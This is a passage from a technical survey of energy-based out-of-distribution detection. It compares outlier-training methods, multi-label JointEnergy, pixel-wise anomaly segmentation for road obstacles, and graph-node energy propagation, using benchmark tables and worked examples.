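| C | 0.040 | 0.120 | −3.22 | 0.25 | 9.5 |

A is ten times as common as B among the training images, but they get the same score. C is five times as common as B but gets a much lower score because it is even more common among the outliers. The tuned energy would rank inputs by density only if the outliers were uniform noise. So even the one version of the energy score whose training determines the energy doesn't measure input density. It depends on the ratio of the training density to the outlier density, which has the advantage of not changing with the choice of coordinates.

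Outlier Exposure has a different ideal solution. Its class probabilities are a mixture of the correct ones and the uniform distribution, so with K classes

MSP = p(in | x) · (c − 1/K) + 1/K

where c is the probability of the most likely class, given that x is in-distribution. The score therefore combines p(in | x) with how clear the class is. Take ten classes, and an input with p(in | x) = 0.9 that could equally well belong to two of them. Its MSP is 0.46 and its ideal energy score is 21.2. An input with p(in | x) = 0.5 and an obvious class has a higher MSP, 0.55, but a lower energy score, 14.0.

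Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example where this harms Outlier Exposure. One side of a one-euro coin looks the same in every country, so a classifier that identifies the issuing country should give every country the same probability for that side. Outlier Exposure teaches it to do the same for an outlier such as a poker chip. The MSP therefore can't distinguish the coin from the chip, although p(in | x) can.

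If the outliers in deployment have the same distribution as those in training, p(in | x) is the best possible score. Otherwise, information about the class may help.

### A second comparison with Outlier Exposure

Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods in experiments that used general photographs from OpenImages as outliers. Besides energy margins and Outlier Exposure, they trained a classifier with an extra background class for outliers and a classifier that shares its network with a discriminator. The table gives FPR95. The means cover seven OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including two kinds of noise. The "near images" come from the other CIFAR dataset.

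| Method | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, near images | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, near images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, MSP | 53.01% | 60.43% | 67.57% | 80.55% |
| Energy margins | 18.59% | 65.60% | 35.91% | 92.76% |
| Background class | 18.83% | 72.00% | 31.14% | 93.94% |
| Discriminator | 19.56% | 77.50% | 31.86% | 95.25% |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.20% | 54.05% | 35.03% | 84.64% |

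Outlier Exposure now has the lower mean FPR95 on both datasets, though only by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. Its classifier was also more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 77.19% compared with 73.47% with energy margins. The plain classifier reached 77.16%, so energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The theorem predicts no such drop, but a real network has to produce the class probabilities and the energy with the same weights.

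The results on near images fit the theory well. Energy margins, the background class and the discriminator all estimate p(in | x), and all three detect near images worse than the plain classifier, which was trained without outliers. This is probably because a CIFAR-100 image looks more like a CIFAR-10 image than like a typical OpenImages photograph, so p(in | x) is high. Outlier Exposure keeps some information about the class and detects these images better than the other three methods.

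The CIFAR-10 model fine-tuned with energy margins learned the task it was trained on. On held-out OpenImages photographs, it had an FPR95 of 1.44%, compared with 3.46% for Outlier Exposure.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned energy models that Liu and colleagues had released with the original Outlier Exposure models. The energy models had been fine-tuned with Tiny Images as outliers. On CIFAR-10, the mean FPR95 was 9.01% for energy and 8.27% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, it was 32.95% for energy and 34.89% for Outlier Exposure. The large lead that Liu and colleagues had reported for energy almost disappeared, even though the comparison used their own models.

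House numbers appear in both studies, so they show which side of the comparison changed. The table gives FPR95 with Tiny Images as outliers.

| Training data | Method | Liu and colleagues | Bitterwolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margins | 1.04% | 1.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 4.36% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy margins | 28.97% | 20.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 65.91% | 34.41% |

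The results for Outlier Exposure changed most. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned it for 10 epochs, while the released models were trained for 100. Their comparison was fair because both methods got the same short training, but it seems to have understated how well Outlier Exposure can perform. The OpenImages comparison has the opposite problem, because energy margins got 10 epochs of fine-tuning and the other methods got the full schedule. A better test would run both methods on both schedules, with several seeds.

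The choice of test images also matters because Outlier Exposure has its clearest advantage on images that closely resemble the training classes. None of Liu and colleagues' six test sets for CIFAR closely resembles those classes.

The choice of outliers may matter even more. The creators of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took their images from Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection have the same source and processing. The released energy model for CIFAR-10, which used these outliers, had an FPR95 of 30.03% on CIFAR-100 images. With OpenImages outliers, the FPR95 was 65.60%. For Outlier Exposure, it rose from 26.12% to 54.05%. The two experiments also used different image augmentation, so the outliers may not explain the whole increase.

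Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a different resizing method can make outliers unsuitable for training, because the network learns to recognize traces of the resizing instead of unfamiliar content. They also tried house numbers as the only training outliers for CIFAR-10. The discriminator then detected house numbers perfectly but had a mean FPR95 of 72.95% on other sets. Multiplying its output by the classifier's top probability (MSP) reduced this to 46.27%. They didn't test energy margins here, but a tuned energy could be combined with the MSP in the same way, since (−E − 5)/18 recovers p(in | x) in the ideal case.

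### Outliers made from the training data

Collecting outliers takes effort, and someone has to remove any pictures of known classes. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead creates artificial outliers from the network's own features. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with the same covariance matrix for all classes, then draws 10,000 feature vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one. The network's last layer turns each vector it keeps into logits, and the energy is computed from these as usual.

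Du and colleagues use a loss without margins. A small network converts the energy into a probability of being in-distribution, and training minimizes the ordinary logistic loss of a discriminator. The ideal output is therefore again p(in | x), with the artificial features as the outliers. They describe the loss as free of hyperparameters, but its weight relative to the main task and the rule for picking outliers still have to be chosen.

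In object detection with the same kind of artificial outliers, FPR95 on driving scenes was 44.27% with the logistic loss and 54.29% with squared hinges. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, it was 47.53% with the logistic loss and 49.75% with the hinges, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs.

On CIFAR-10, with Liu and colleagues' network architecture and test sets, VOS lowered energy's FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87%. Fine-tuning on real outliers had lowered it to 3.32%. The benefit of VOS can be smaller on other networks. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports benchmark results for a ResNet-18 in which VOS had an FPR95 of 45.97%, compared with 48.24% for untuned energy, but a slightly lower AUROC than untuned energy.

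That paper makes its own outliers by rotating, blurring or otherwise transforming the training images. The source of the outliers made a large difference in one of its experiments, where a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters had to detect handwritten digits. Before fine-tuning, the energy score had an AUROC of 89.6%. Fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised it only to 91.4%, while transformed training images raised it to 98.6% and other handwritten characters to 99.8%.

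### Unlabeled deployment data

A deployed classifier meets real unfamiliar inputs all the time, mixed with familiar ones and without labels. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, model these inputs as a mixture:

p_wild = (1 − π) · p_in + π · p_out

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. One could simply treat the whole mixture as outliers in the energy-margin loss. In an ideal network the ranking would survive, because p_in / p_wild rises whenever p_in / p_out does. But the gap would shrink. If π is 0.1, Theorem 3 gives an input that is never an outlier a score of only 14.5 instead of 23, while an input that never occurs in the training data still gets 5. Training would also keep pushing the energy of familiar inputs in both directions.

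Their method, WOODS, uses constrained optimization to minimize the share of deployment data that the detector accepts, with limits on the classification loss and on how many labeled familiar inputs the detector rejects. Suppose 10% of the deployment data is unfamiliar (π = 0.1) and the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The familiar inputs it accepts then make up 85.5% of the deployment data, and the unfamiliar inputs it accepts add a tenth of its false positive rate. With the familiar part fixed, the detector can reduce the total only by rejecting more unfamiliar inputs.

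However, any error in estimating the total is multiplied by ten in the false positive rate. The bound proved by Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore contains a factor of 1/π, so rare novelties require more data. Their proof also assumes a limit on the model's flexibility, which they acknowledge deep networks tend not to satisfy. They conjecture that weight decay, joint training on both tasks and a small learning rate make up for this.

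On CIFAR-100, WOODS's average FPR95 was 7.36 points lower than Outlier Exposure's. Some of this advantage may come from WOODS's outliers matching the test data better, which is the reason for using deployment data.

Deployment data may also contain altered images of known classes, such as corrupted digits. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) finds that WOODS can classify these images poorly and adds an energy margin that moves the detection boundary.

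### Outliers that resemble some classes more than others

A classifier may assign most of the outliers to a few of its classes. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, penalize outliers from these classes more heavily. They count how many outliers the original classifier assigns to each class, convert the counts into shares q_k, and compute for each outlier

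Z(x) = Σ_k p(k | x) · q_k

They then raise the outlier's margin from m_out to m_out + αZ and multiply its squared hinge by Z. (The paper prints the outlier hinge with the opposite sign from Liu and colleagues' loss, which would push outliers towards low energy.)

Suppose three classes receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the outliers, and α is 10. An outlier with class probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has Z = 0.56 and a margin of 0.6. One with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) has Z = 0.135 and a margin of −3.65. If both have an energy of −10, the penalty is 62.9 for the first and 5.4 for the second, compared with 25 for each under the original loss.

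Choi and colleagues report better detection than with the original energy loss or Outlier Exposure, both on CIFAR and on versions of it with very unequal class sizes. But the balancing may not explain all of the gain on standard CIFAR-100. They raise the shares q_k to a power γ, set to 0.025 for CIFAR-100, and rescale them to add up to one. A class with ten times as many outliers as another then gets only 1.06 times the weight. Z is close to 1/100 for every outlier, so the method mainly moves the margin from −5 to about −4 and makes the outlier penalty about a hundred times weaker. Running the method with γ = 0 would separate these effects from the balancing.

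Other methods select the outliers instead of reweighting them. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two such methods. POEM uses posterior sampling to find informative outliers, and DOS clusters the outliers to get a diverse selection.

### Fixed margins or energy differences

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* objects to the margins on theoretical grounds. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, lowering the energy of training images raises their modelled density only if Z stays fixed, and fine-tuning changes Z. The paper estimates Z by summing over benchmark images and shows that it fluctuates strongly during training. It therefore proposes a loss on energy differences, in which log Z cancels:

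loss = −log σ((E(x_out) − E(x_in)) / β)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and β is a constant. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.)

The objection is a good reason not to describe the margin loss as maximum likelihood. It doesn't show that the loss harms detection, because the normalizing constant Z doesn't affect how the trained network ranks inputs.

The new loss doesn't aim at the input density either. Given a training image and an outlier in unknown order, the odds that a is the training image and b the outlier are p_in(a) · p_out(b) to p_in(b) · p_out(a). The expected loss is lowest when the energy difference, divided by β, equals the logarithm of these odds, which happens when

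−E(x) = β · log(p_in(x) / p_out(x)) + constant

This ranks inputs in the same order as 18p + 5. The two losses have the same ideal detector, so any difference in results must come from how well real networks learn it.

The paper compares them on ResNet-18 networks, using transformed training images as outliers. The table gives FPR95 averaged over three networks and six OOD sets.

| Training data | Energy, no fine-tuning | Margins | Differences |
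|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.24% | 15.61% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.26% | 49.78% | 39.25% |

The two losses perform equally well on CIFAR-10, and the new one is clearly better on CIFAR-100. But the runs with the new loss used twenty times the loss weight and ten times the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

Images similar to the training data again cause problems. When the CIFAR-100 classifier had to detect CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 rose from 59.21% without fine-tuning to 63.35% with margins and 69.94% with differences. The paper suggests that some transformed images resemble CIFAR-10 images too closely. The effect reversed on a larger network, a ResNet-50, where fine-tuning with differences lowered FPR95 from 91.35% to 33.38%, although the untuned score was far worse there than on the smaller network.

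Liu and colleagues had also tried a single hinge loss on the difference between the two energies. The difference could be stable while the energies themselves kept drifting, and training was more stable with two margins. The newer loss also leaves the energies free to drift, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss.

One drawback of fixed margins is that suitable values depend on the scale of a network's logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, sets them to the median energies of familiar images and outliers before fine-tuning. The hinges also don't limit energies beyond the margins, which *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* identifies as a problem when neighboring nodes share their scores.

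For laser-scan data, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) replaces the margins with separate logits for outliers. It trains the energy gap between these and the class logits, so adding the same constant to every logit no longer changes the score. Energy-margin fine-tuning relies on such shifts to change the score, whereas this method represents outliers explicitly, much as a background class does.

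For vision-language models, *ΔEnergy* trains and scores with a change in energy during image-text alignment, rather than with the energy itself. With ImageNet as the training data, its FPR95 on new classes was 46.40%, compared with 76.72% for ordinary energy and 51.72% for the MSP. Most of the improvement over energy therefore only makes up for energy's poor performance on these models.

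## Energy scores for images with several labels or a label per pixel

The energy formula assumes a classifier that picks one class for the whole image. Researchers have adapted the score to images with several labels, such as a street photograph containing a person, a dog and a car, and to tasks that need a class for every pixel, such as self-driving. The training loss for several labels per image determines the value of every logit, so the logit-shift problem largely disappears, but it remains fully present when each pixel gets one label.

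### One energy for each label

A multi-label classifier answers a separate yes-or-no question for each of K labels. It turns each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (1 + exp(f_k))

These probabilities don't have to add up to one. The loss for each label is −log p_k if the label is present and −log(1 − p_k) if it is absent. An image counts as OOD only if it has none of the K labels.

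The sigmoid is a softmax over two logits, f_k for "present" and 0 for "absent", so each label has its own energy, −log(1 + exp(f_k)). Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, add up the negative energies of all the labels:

JointEnergy = Σ_k log(1 + exp(f_k))

A higher JointEnergy means a more familiar image, despite the name. A clearly present label adds roughly its logit to the sum, and a clearly absent one adds almost nothing.

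| Logits | Maximum logit | JointEnergy | Π (1 − p_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, −4, −4) | 2.5 | 2.62 | 0.073 |
| (2, 1.5, −4) | 2.0 | 3.85 | 0.021 |

The maximum logit favors the first image, while JointEnergy favors the second because two labels support it.

The last column gives another way to interpret the score. Since 1 − p_k equals 1 / (1 + exp(f_k)), JointEnergy equals −log Π (1 − p_k). If the labels are independent given the image, this product is the predicted probability that the image is OOD, which the task defines as having none of the labels. This is a good reason to use JointEnergy, and it doesn't depend on input density.

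Labels are independent given the image if learning that one is correct doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Suppose a blurred animal is certainly either a dog or a cat, with equal probability. Each label gets 0.5, so multiplying the probabilities that each is absent gives 0.25, although the true probability that neither applies is zero. If a different image contains either both animals or neither, again with equal probability, the product is still 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. JointEnergy gives the two images the same score because each label has the same probability in both.

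If every training image contains at least one known label, the classifier also has no training examples in which all the labels are absent, even though it has many in which any given label is absent.

### Logit shifts and density with sigmoids

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax probabilities unchanged but changes sigmoid probabilities. For example, adding 1 to each of the logits (2, 1.5, −4) raises the sigmoid probabilities from 0.88, 0.82 and 0.02 to 0.95, 0.92 and 0.05, which changes the loss. Each logit equals log(p_k / (1 − p_k)), where p_k is the probability of label k, so the correct probabilities for an image's labels determine its JointEnergy.

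That value depends only on the label probabilities, so it is still not a log density. Making an image more or less common without changing its label probabilities leaves the ideal score unchanged. A label with a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the score, so an image with four such labels scores about 18.4, even if images with one label are far more common.

Wang and colleagues do offer a density interpretation. They treat 1 + exp(f_k) as the unnormalized density of images that have label k. Bayes' rule and the independence assumption then lead to

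JointEnergy = log p(x | all K labels present) + (K − 1) · log p(x) + constant

They argue that both terms should be higher for familiar images. The first term is odd because it concerns images that contain every label at once, whereas the average training image in MS-COCO, one of their datasets, has about three of the 80 labels.

The starting assumption is a bigger problem than independence. Combined with the sigmoid, it requires p(x) to be proportional to (1 + exp(f_k))² / exp(f_k) for every label k. For two images with logits (4, −4) and (4, 0), this formula gives equal densities when applied to the first label, but gives the first image about 14 times the density of the other when applied to the second label. These results contradict each other, so the assumption fails for any classifier that produces these logits.

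Wang and colleagues note that their experiments don't require independence. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) reports that Zhang and Taneva-Popova later found joint energy to be the optimal probabilistic approach. That would make sense if "optimal" refers to the probability that an image has no known label, but the summed energy still wouldn't be a density.

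### Experiments with several labels

Wang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on the photo datasets MS-COCO, PASCAL VOC (20 labels) and NUS-WIDE (81 labels). The OOD images came from ImageNet categories outside each label set, such as dolphins and croissants for MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC.

| Score | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
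| MSP | 79.90% / 73.70% | 74.05% / 79.32% | 88.50% / 60.81% |
| Maximum logit | 43.53% / 89.11% | 45.06% / 89.22% | 56.46% / 83.58% |
| Sum of logits | 95.46% / 61.81% | 87.18% / 72.68% | 96.53% / 51.75% |
| Sum of probabilities | 45.04% / 89.32% | 38.57% / 86.53% | 50.84% / 83.82% |
| JointEnergy | 33.48% / 92.70% | 41.01% / 91.10% | 48.98% / 88.30% |

The MSP does badly because it applies a softmax to logits that were not trained to compete, so an image with two obvious labels gets a low score. Adding up the raw logits is worse, because most labels are absent from any given image and small differences between their large negative logits outweigh the logits of the labels that are present. Summing probabilities avoids this, but a probability can't exceed 1, so logits of 5 and 8 count almost the same. JointEnergy ignores absent labels and still distinguishes strong evidence from very strong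 evidence.

Taking the largest label energy instead of the sum gives the same AUROC as the maximum logit on all three datasets, because log(1 + exp(f)) increases with f and so leaves the ranking unchanged. The improvement therefore comes from adding labels together. On MS-COCO, summing only the three highest label energies lowers FPR95 from 43.53% to 37.85%, more than half of the total improvement.

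The gain depends on the network. With a ResNet-101, JointEnergy lowered FPR95 on MS-COCO by only 3 points, from 34.54% to 31.51%, although the gain on NUS-WIDE was still almost 8 points.

Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, repeated the comparison over five training runs. JointEnergy again beat the maximum logit on all three datasets. On MS-COCO, its average FPR95 was 38.81%, compared with 49.27% for the maximum logit. Their networks produce separate evidence for and against each label, and a score that uses both kinds did slightly better than JointEnergy, at 37.20%. Using only the evidence for each label gave 38.84%, almost the same as JointEnergy, so the improvement came from the evidence against each label.

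Aguilar and colleagues also show OOD images that JointEnergy wrongly accepted. Most of these activated several labels, perhaps because they contained similar-looking animals or familiar backgrounds such as grass and sky. JointEnergy sums over labels, so weak resemblances add up. Ten labels with a probability of 0.2 each give the same JointEnergy as one label with a probability of 0.89.

### Rare labels and easy test images

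*EDGE* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that JointEnergy tends to reject familiar images whose only labels are rare ones. A network sees few examples of a rare label and gives that label lower logits even when it is present. A true log density might also be low for such images, since they are uncommon, but a detector that rejects them raises false alarms.

Sun and colleagues tried three losses that give more weight to rare labels, and all three made detection much worse. On MS-COCO with textures as the OOD images, FPR95 was 33.81% with the ordinary loss and between 81% and 99.96% with the other three.

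They also compared ten scores on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on MS-COCO. On textures, FPR95 was 11.19% for the maximum logit, 9.11% for the standard log-sum-exp energy, 7.20% for JointEnergy and 5.76% for ViM, which combines features and logits. On iSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, JointEnergy had the lowest FPR95, at 26.05%, compared with 36.41% for ViM.

EDGE trains on auxiliary outliers. One loss term trains the network to predict that every label is absent from an outlier, and another widens the gap in JointEnergy between outliers and the lowest-scoring training images. This lowered FPR95 to 3.09% on textures and 18.45% on iSUN, with almost no loss of labeling accuracy. By contrast, the energy-margin fine-tuning designed for single-label classifiers trains a different score from JointEnergy, and it raised JointEnergy's FPR95 on textures from 7.20% to 38.60%.

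The usual test images may also favor JointEnergy. Zolfi, Amit and colleagues (2022) point out in *YolOOD* that the standard OOD sets contain images with a single object class, which they call an oversimplified setup. If familiar images contain several objects and OOD images only one, a score that adds up evidence across labels can separate the two partly by the number of objects. The researchers built new OOD sets in which images contain several unknown objects, and used them to test an OOD detector based on object detection.

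*CMOOD* (2024) questions the definition of the task, arguing that a new combination of known labels could count as OOD. JointEnergy can't detect such combinations because it gives a high score to any image with several confidently predicted labels, however strange the combination.

### An energy for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to each pixel of an image. The network computes K logits per pixel and applies a softmax, so the ordinary energy formula works pixel by pixel and produces a map of unfamiliar regions. The softmax also reintroduces the logit-shift problem.

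Most of the research is about obstacles on roads. A network trained on city streets may label a crate lying in the street as "road", and an energy map should mark the crate as unfamiliar. The benchmarks treat anomalous pixels as positives, so FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

Average precision (AP) is the fraction of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the anomalies. It matters because anomalies are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of a two-megapixel image and FPR95 is 15%. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector flags 19,000 anomalous pixels and 297,000 normal ones, so only 6% of the flagged pixels are anomalous.

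Many false alarms occur at the edges of objects. The features of a pixel on the border between a car and the road mix information from both, and neither class may get a high logit. The following logits are made up to show the effect:

| Pixel | Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | (12, 2, 2) | 1.00 | 12.00 |
| Edge between road and car | (7, 7, 2) | 0.50 | 7.70 |
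| Unknown obstacle | (8, 3, 2) | 0.99 | 8.01 |

The tie between the two classes badly distorts the MSP. It distorts energy less, because a tie raises the energy score, but here the edge still scores as slightly less familiar than the obstacle.

Rare classes and rare labels cause false alarms for similar reasons. If the network gives lower logits to traffic signs than to road, a single threshold will flag more of the signs. Jung and colleagues tried to correct both this problem and the one at object edges with standardized max logits. Their method rescales the maximum logit separately for each predicted class and replaces scores at edges with those of nearby pixels.

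Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this correction on their own network in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, which includes many kinds of normal pixels, it lowered the maximum logit's FPR95 from 42.21% to 33.49%. On the larger LostAndFound test set, which counts only the drivable area, it raised FPR95 from 15.56% to 44.48%. They attribute the increase to the fact that nearly all the normal pixels there are road, which leaves few class differences to correct.

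### PEBAL: energy and an abstention class

Tian and colleagues' own method, PEBAL, adds an abstention class to the segmentation network. For a normal pixel of class y, the main loss is

loss = −log(p_y + p_abstain / a), with a = E²

The paper prints logits in place of these probabilities, but a logit can be negative, so the logarithm may be undefined. A larger penalty a gives the network less credit for abstaining. Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty, while PEBAL varies it with the pixel's energy over the ordinary classes.

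Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and the abstention class 0.90. At an energy of −12, the penalty is 144 and the loss is 4.12. At −6, the penalty is 36 and the loss is 3.35, and at −2, the penalty is 4 and the loss is 1.45. The penalty for abstaining therefore falls as a pixel looks less familiar, while its energy is negative. Because the formula squares the energy, the penalty would rise again if the energy went above zero.

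PEBAL also uses the energy-margin loss, with margins of −12 and −6, and adds a small penalty for differences between neighboring pixels. The training outliers are objects cut from MS-COCO photographs and pasted into street scenes. PEBAL fine-tunes only the last block of the network. At test time, the anomaly score is the energy over the ordinary classes, smoothed across nearby pixels, so the abstention class affects the score only through training.

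The table gives AP followed by FPR95. The first three rows use the same network without fine-tuning.

| Score | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.20% / 18.56% | 4.59% / 40.59% | 19.09% / 23.99% | 15.72% / 71.38% |
| Maximum logit | 65.45% / 15.56% | 14.59% / 42.21% | 38.64% / 18.26% | 18.98% / 70.48% |
| Energy | 66.37% / 15.69% | 16.05% / 41.78% | 41.68% / 17.78% | 19.54% / 70.17% |
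| PEBAL | 78.29% / 0.81% | 58.81% / 4.76% | 92.08% / 1.52% | 45.10% / 44.58% |

As with whole images, energy and the maximum logit are almost interchangeable on this network. Both have a much higher AP than the MSP on the first three datasets, although on Fishyscapes LostAndFound the MSP has a slightly lower FPR95. The ranking of the three scores can also change with the network. On a ResNet-101, energy's FPR95 on Fishyscapes Static was 37.32%, worse than the maximum logit (28.50%) and the MSP (34.10%).

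PEBAL improves greatly on all three, and an ablation on LostAndFound shows that energy margins explain only part of the gain. Margins alone gave an FPR95 of 8.92%, and abstention with a fixed penalty gave 3.81%. Combining the two, with the penalty set by the energy, gave 1.19%, and adding the remaining loss terms lowered it to 0.81%.

The outliers don't have to resemble real road hazards. With only one MS-COCO class as the source of pasted objects, FPR95 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound averaged 6.97%, compared with 5.11% for three quarters of the classes. One possible explanation is that the network partly learns to recognize pasting. PEBAL's AP is highest on Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are pasted objects, but its FPR95 is lowest on LostAndFound, which contains real obstacles, so recognizing pasting can't fully explain its performance. On Road Anomaly, which has varied photographs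 of animals, rocks and cones, PEBAL still flags 44.58% of normal pixels, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective there.

### DenseHybrid: log-sum-exp and a discriminator

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, interpret a pixel's log-sum-exp as an unnormalized log density. They don't rely on it alone, because density models can give outliers a higher likelihood than familiar data. They therefore add a discriminator, a small extra output that estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier. A discriminator has its own weakness, since it may fail on anomalies unlike the outliers it was trained on. The combined anomaly score is

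s(x) = log P(outlier | x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

and a higher value means a less familiar pixel. Suppose the discriminator gives a pixel an outlier probability of only 0.01, but its log-sum-exp is just 3. The score is −7.6. A pixel with the same outlier probability and a log-sum-exp of 8 scores −12.6, and one with an outlier probability of 0.90 and a log-sum-exp of 8 scores −8.1. The low log-sum-exp is enough to rank the first pixel as the most anomalous, although the discriminator missed it.

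In its original form, the training objective raises the log density of normal pixels and lowers that of outliers, so log Z cancels. Grcić and colleagues then drop the term for normal pixels, arguing that cross-entropy already raises their density. But cross-entropy doesn't determine the level of the logits. The remaining term lowers the log-sum-exp of outliers and, unlike a margin loss, has no stopping point, so in an ideal network the log-sum-exp would fall without limit wherever outliers can occur. The trained score is useful for separating normal pixels from outliers, but this objective doesn't make it a density.

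An ablation on the Fishyscapes validation sets compares the parts, again with AP followed by FPR95:

| Score | LostAndFound | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 42.9% / 42.1% | 47.8% / 41.6% |
| Log-sum-exp only | 60.5% / 7.4% | 54.2% / 6.2% |
| Both | 63.8% / 6.1% | 60.0% / 4.9% |

Log-sum-exp accounts for most of the performance, and the discriminator adds a modest improvement. Training on outliers affected both parts, so the middle row doesn't show how well energy works in an ordinary segmentation network.

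On the hidden Fishyscapes test sets, DenseHybrid and PEBAL perform similarly on real obstacles, with FPR95s of 6.2% and 7.58% respectively and APs of about 44%. PEBAL is better on pasted objects, with an AP of 92.38% against DenseHybrid's 72.3%. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of real photographs, DenseHybrid has an FPR95 of 9.8% for large anomalies, compared with 72.1% for the MSP, and 0.2% for small obstacles, compared with 16.6% for the MSP.

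Grcić and colleagues also measured how abstention affects segmentation. For each class, they divided the number of correctly labeled pixels by the number that belong to the class or were assigned to it, then averaged over classes. On StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes, DenseHybrid's network scored 63.0% when anomalies were left out. With anomalies included and a threshold meant to catch 95% of them, the score fell to 45.8%. Even a good anomaly detector discards many correct labels at a threshold this strict. The drop was larger with the MSP, from 65.0% to 35.1%.

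### Energy with feature geometry

A more recent combination needs neither outliers nor retraining. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, start from the main directions in which the features of normal pixels vary. For a new pixel, they measure how much of its distance from the average feature vector lies along these directions:

geometry score = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

Here h is the pixel's feature vector, μ is the average for normal pixels, and P projects onto the main directions. If h − μ has length 5 and its projection has length 4, the score is 0.8. The ratio ignores the length of h − μ, so an anomaly that lies in a familiar direction but produces weak logits can still get a high score, though energy can catch it. The method puts both scores on a common scale using only normal pixels, then weights the ratio by 0.6 and negative energy by 0.4.

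The test used a small subset of MUAD, a dataset for autonomous driving, with 19 known classes.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks, entropy | 81.24% |
| Energy only | 81.71% |
| Geometry only | 82.80% |
| Energy and geometry | 85.39% |

Energy was the weaker of the two components, but adding it to geometry raised the AUROC by 2.6 points, so it contributed information that the ratio did not capture. The combined score also beat the ensemble, which runs several networks on every image. The comparison covers one small dataset and does not report variation between training runs.

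The combined score loses its advantage over the ensemble at a threshold that catches 98% of anomalous pixels, where the ensemble flags fewer normal pixels. Zhang, Huang and Cao suggest that energy may be responsible, because it gives some difficult but normal pixels scores that mark them as very unfamiliar.

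## Energy scores for the nodes of a graph

A graph represents linked items, with the items as nodes and the links as edges. Cora, a standard test case, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, and a classifier assigns it to one of seven topics. Each node gets its own logits and energy, like a pixel in segmentation.

### A node and its neighborhood

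A graph neural network classifies a node using its neighbors' features as well as its own. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer replaces a node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbors' vectors, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's logits depend on every node within two links of it.

If a new paper cites an old one, the old paper's logits can change even though its text hasn't. The input is therefore a node's features x together with its neighborhood G, and the energy becomes

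E(x, G) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x, G))

Reading this score as a log density requires a density over pairs (x, G), with a normalizing constant Z that covers every feature vector and every possible neighborhood of any size. The nodes are also not independent draws. In a citation network, linked papers have overlapping neighborhoods, so multiplying their densities doesn't give the density of the graph, and the whole network is in one sense a single sample.

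In *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this energy as a score and repeat Liu and colleagues' argument that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training data. The argument overlooks logit shifts here too. In *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the density claim on artificial two-dimensional points drawn from eight bell curves. Even there, the energy from a classifier's logits did not capture their distribution.

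### How GNNSafe mixes energies

Wu and colleagues' method, GNNSafe, first computes each node's energy from its logits. It then repeatedly mixes that energy with the average energy of the node's neighbors:

new E_i = α · E_i + (1 − α) · (average E over the neighbors of i)

They use two rounds with α = 0.5. The mixing needs no training and works the same way on negative energies, which the example below uses.

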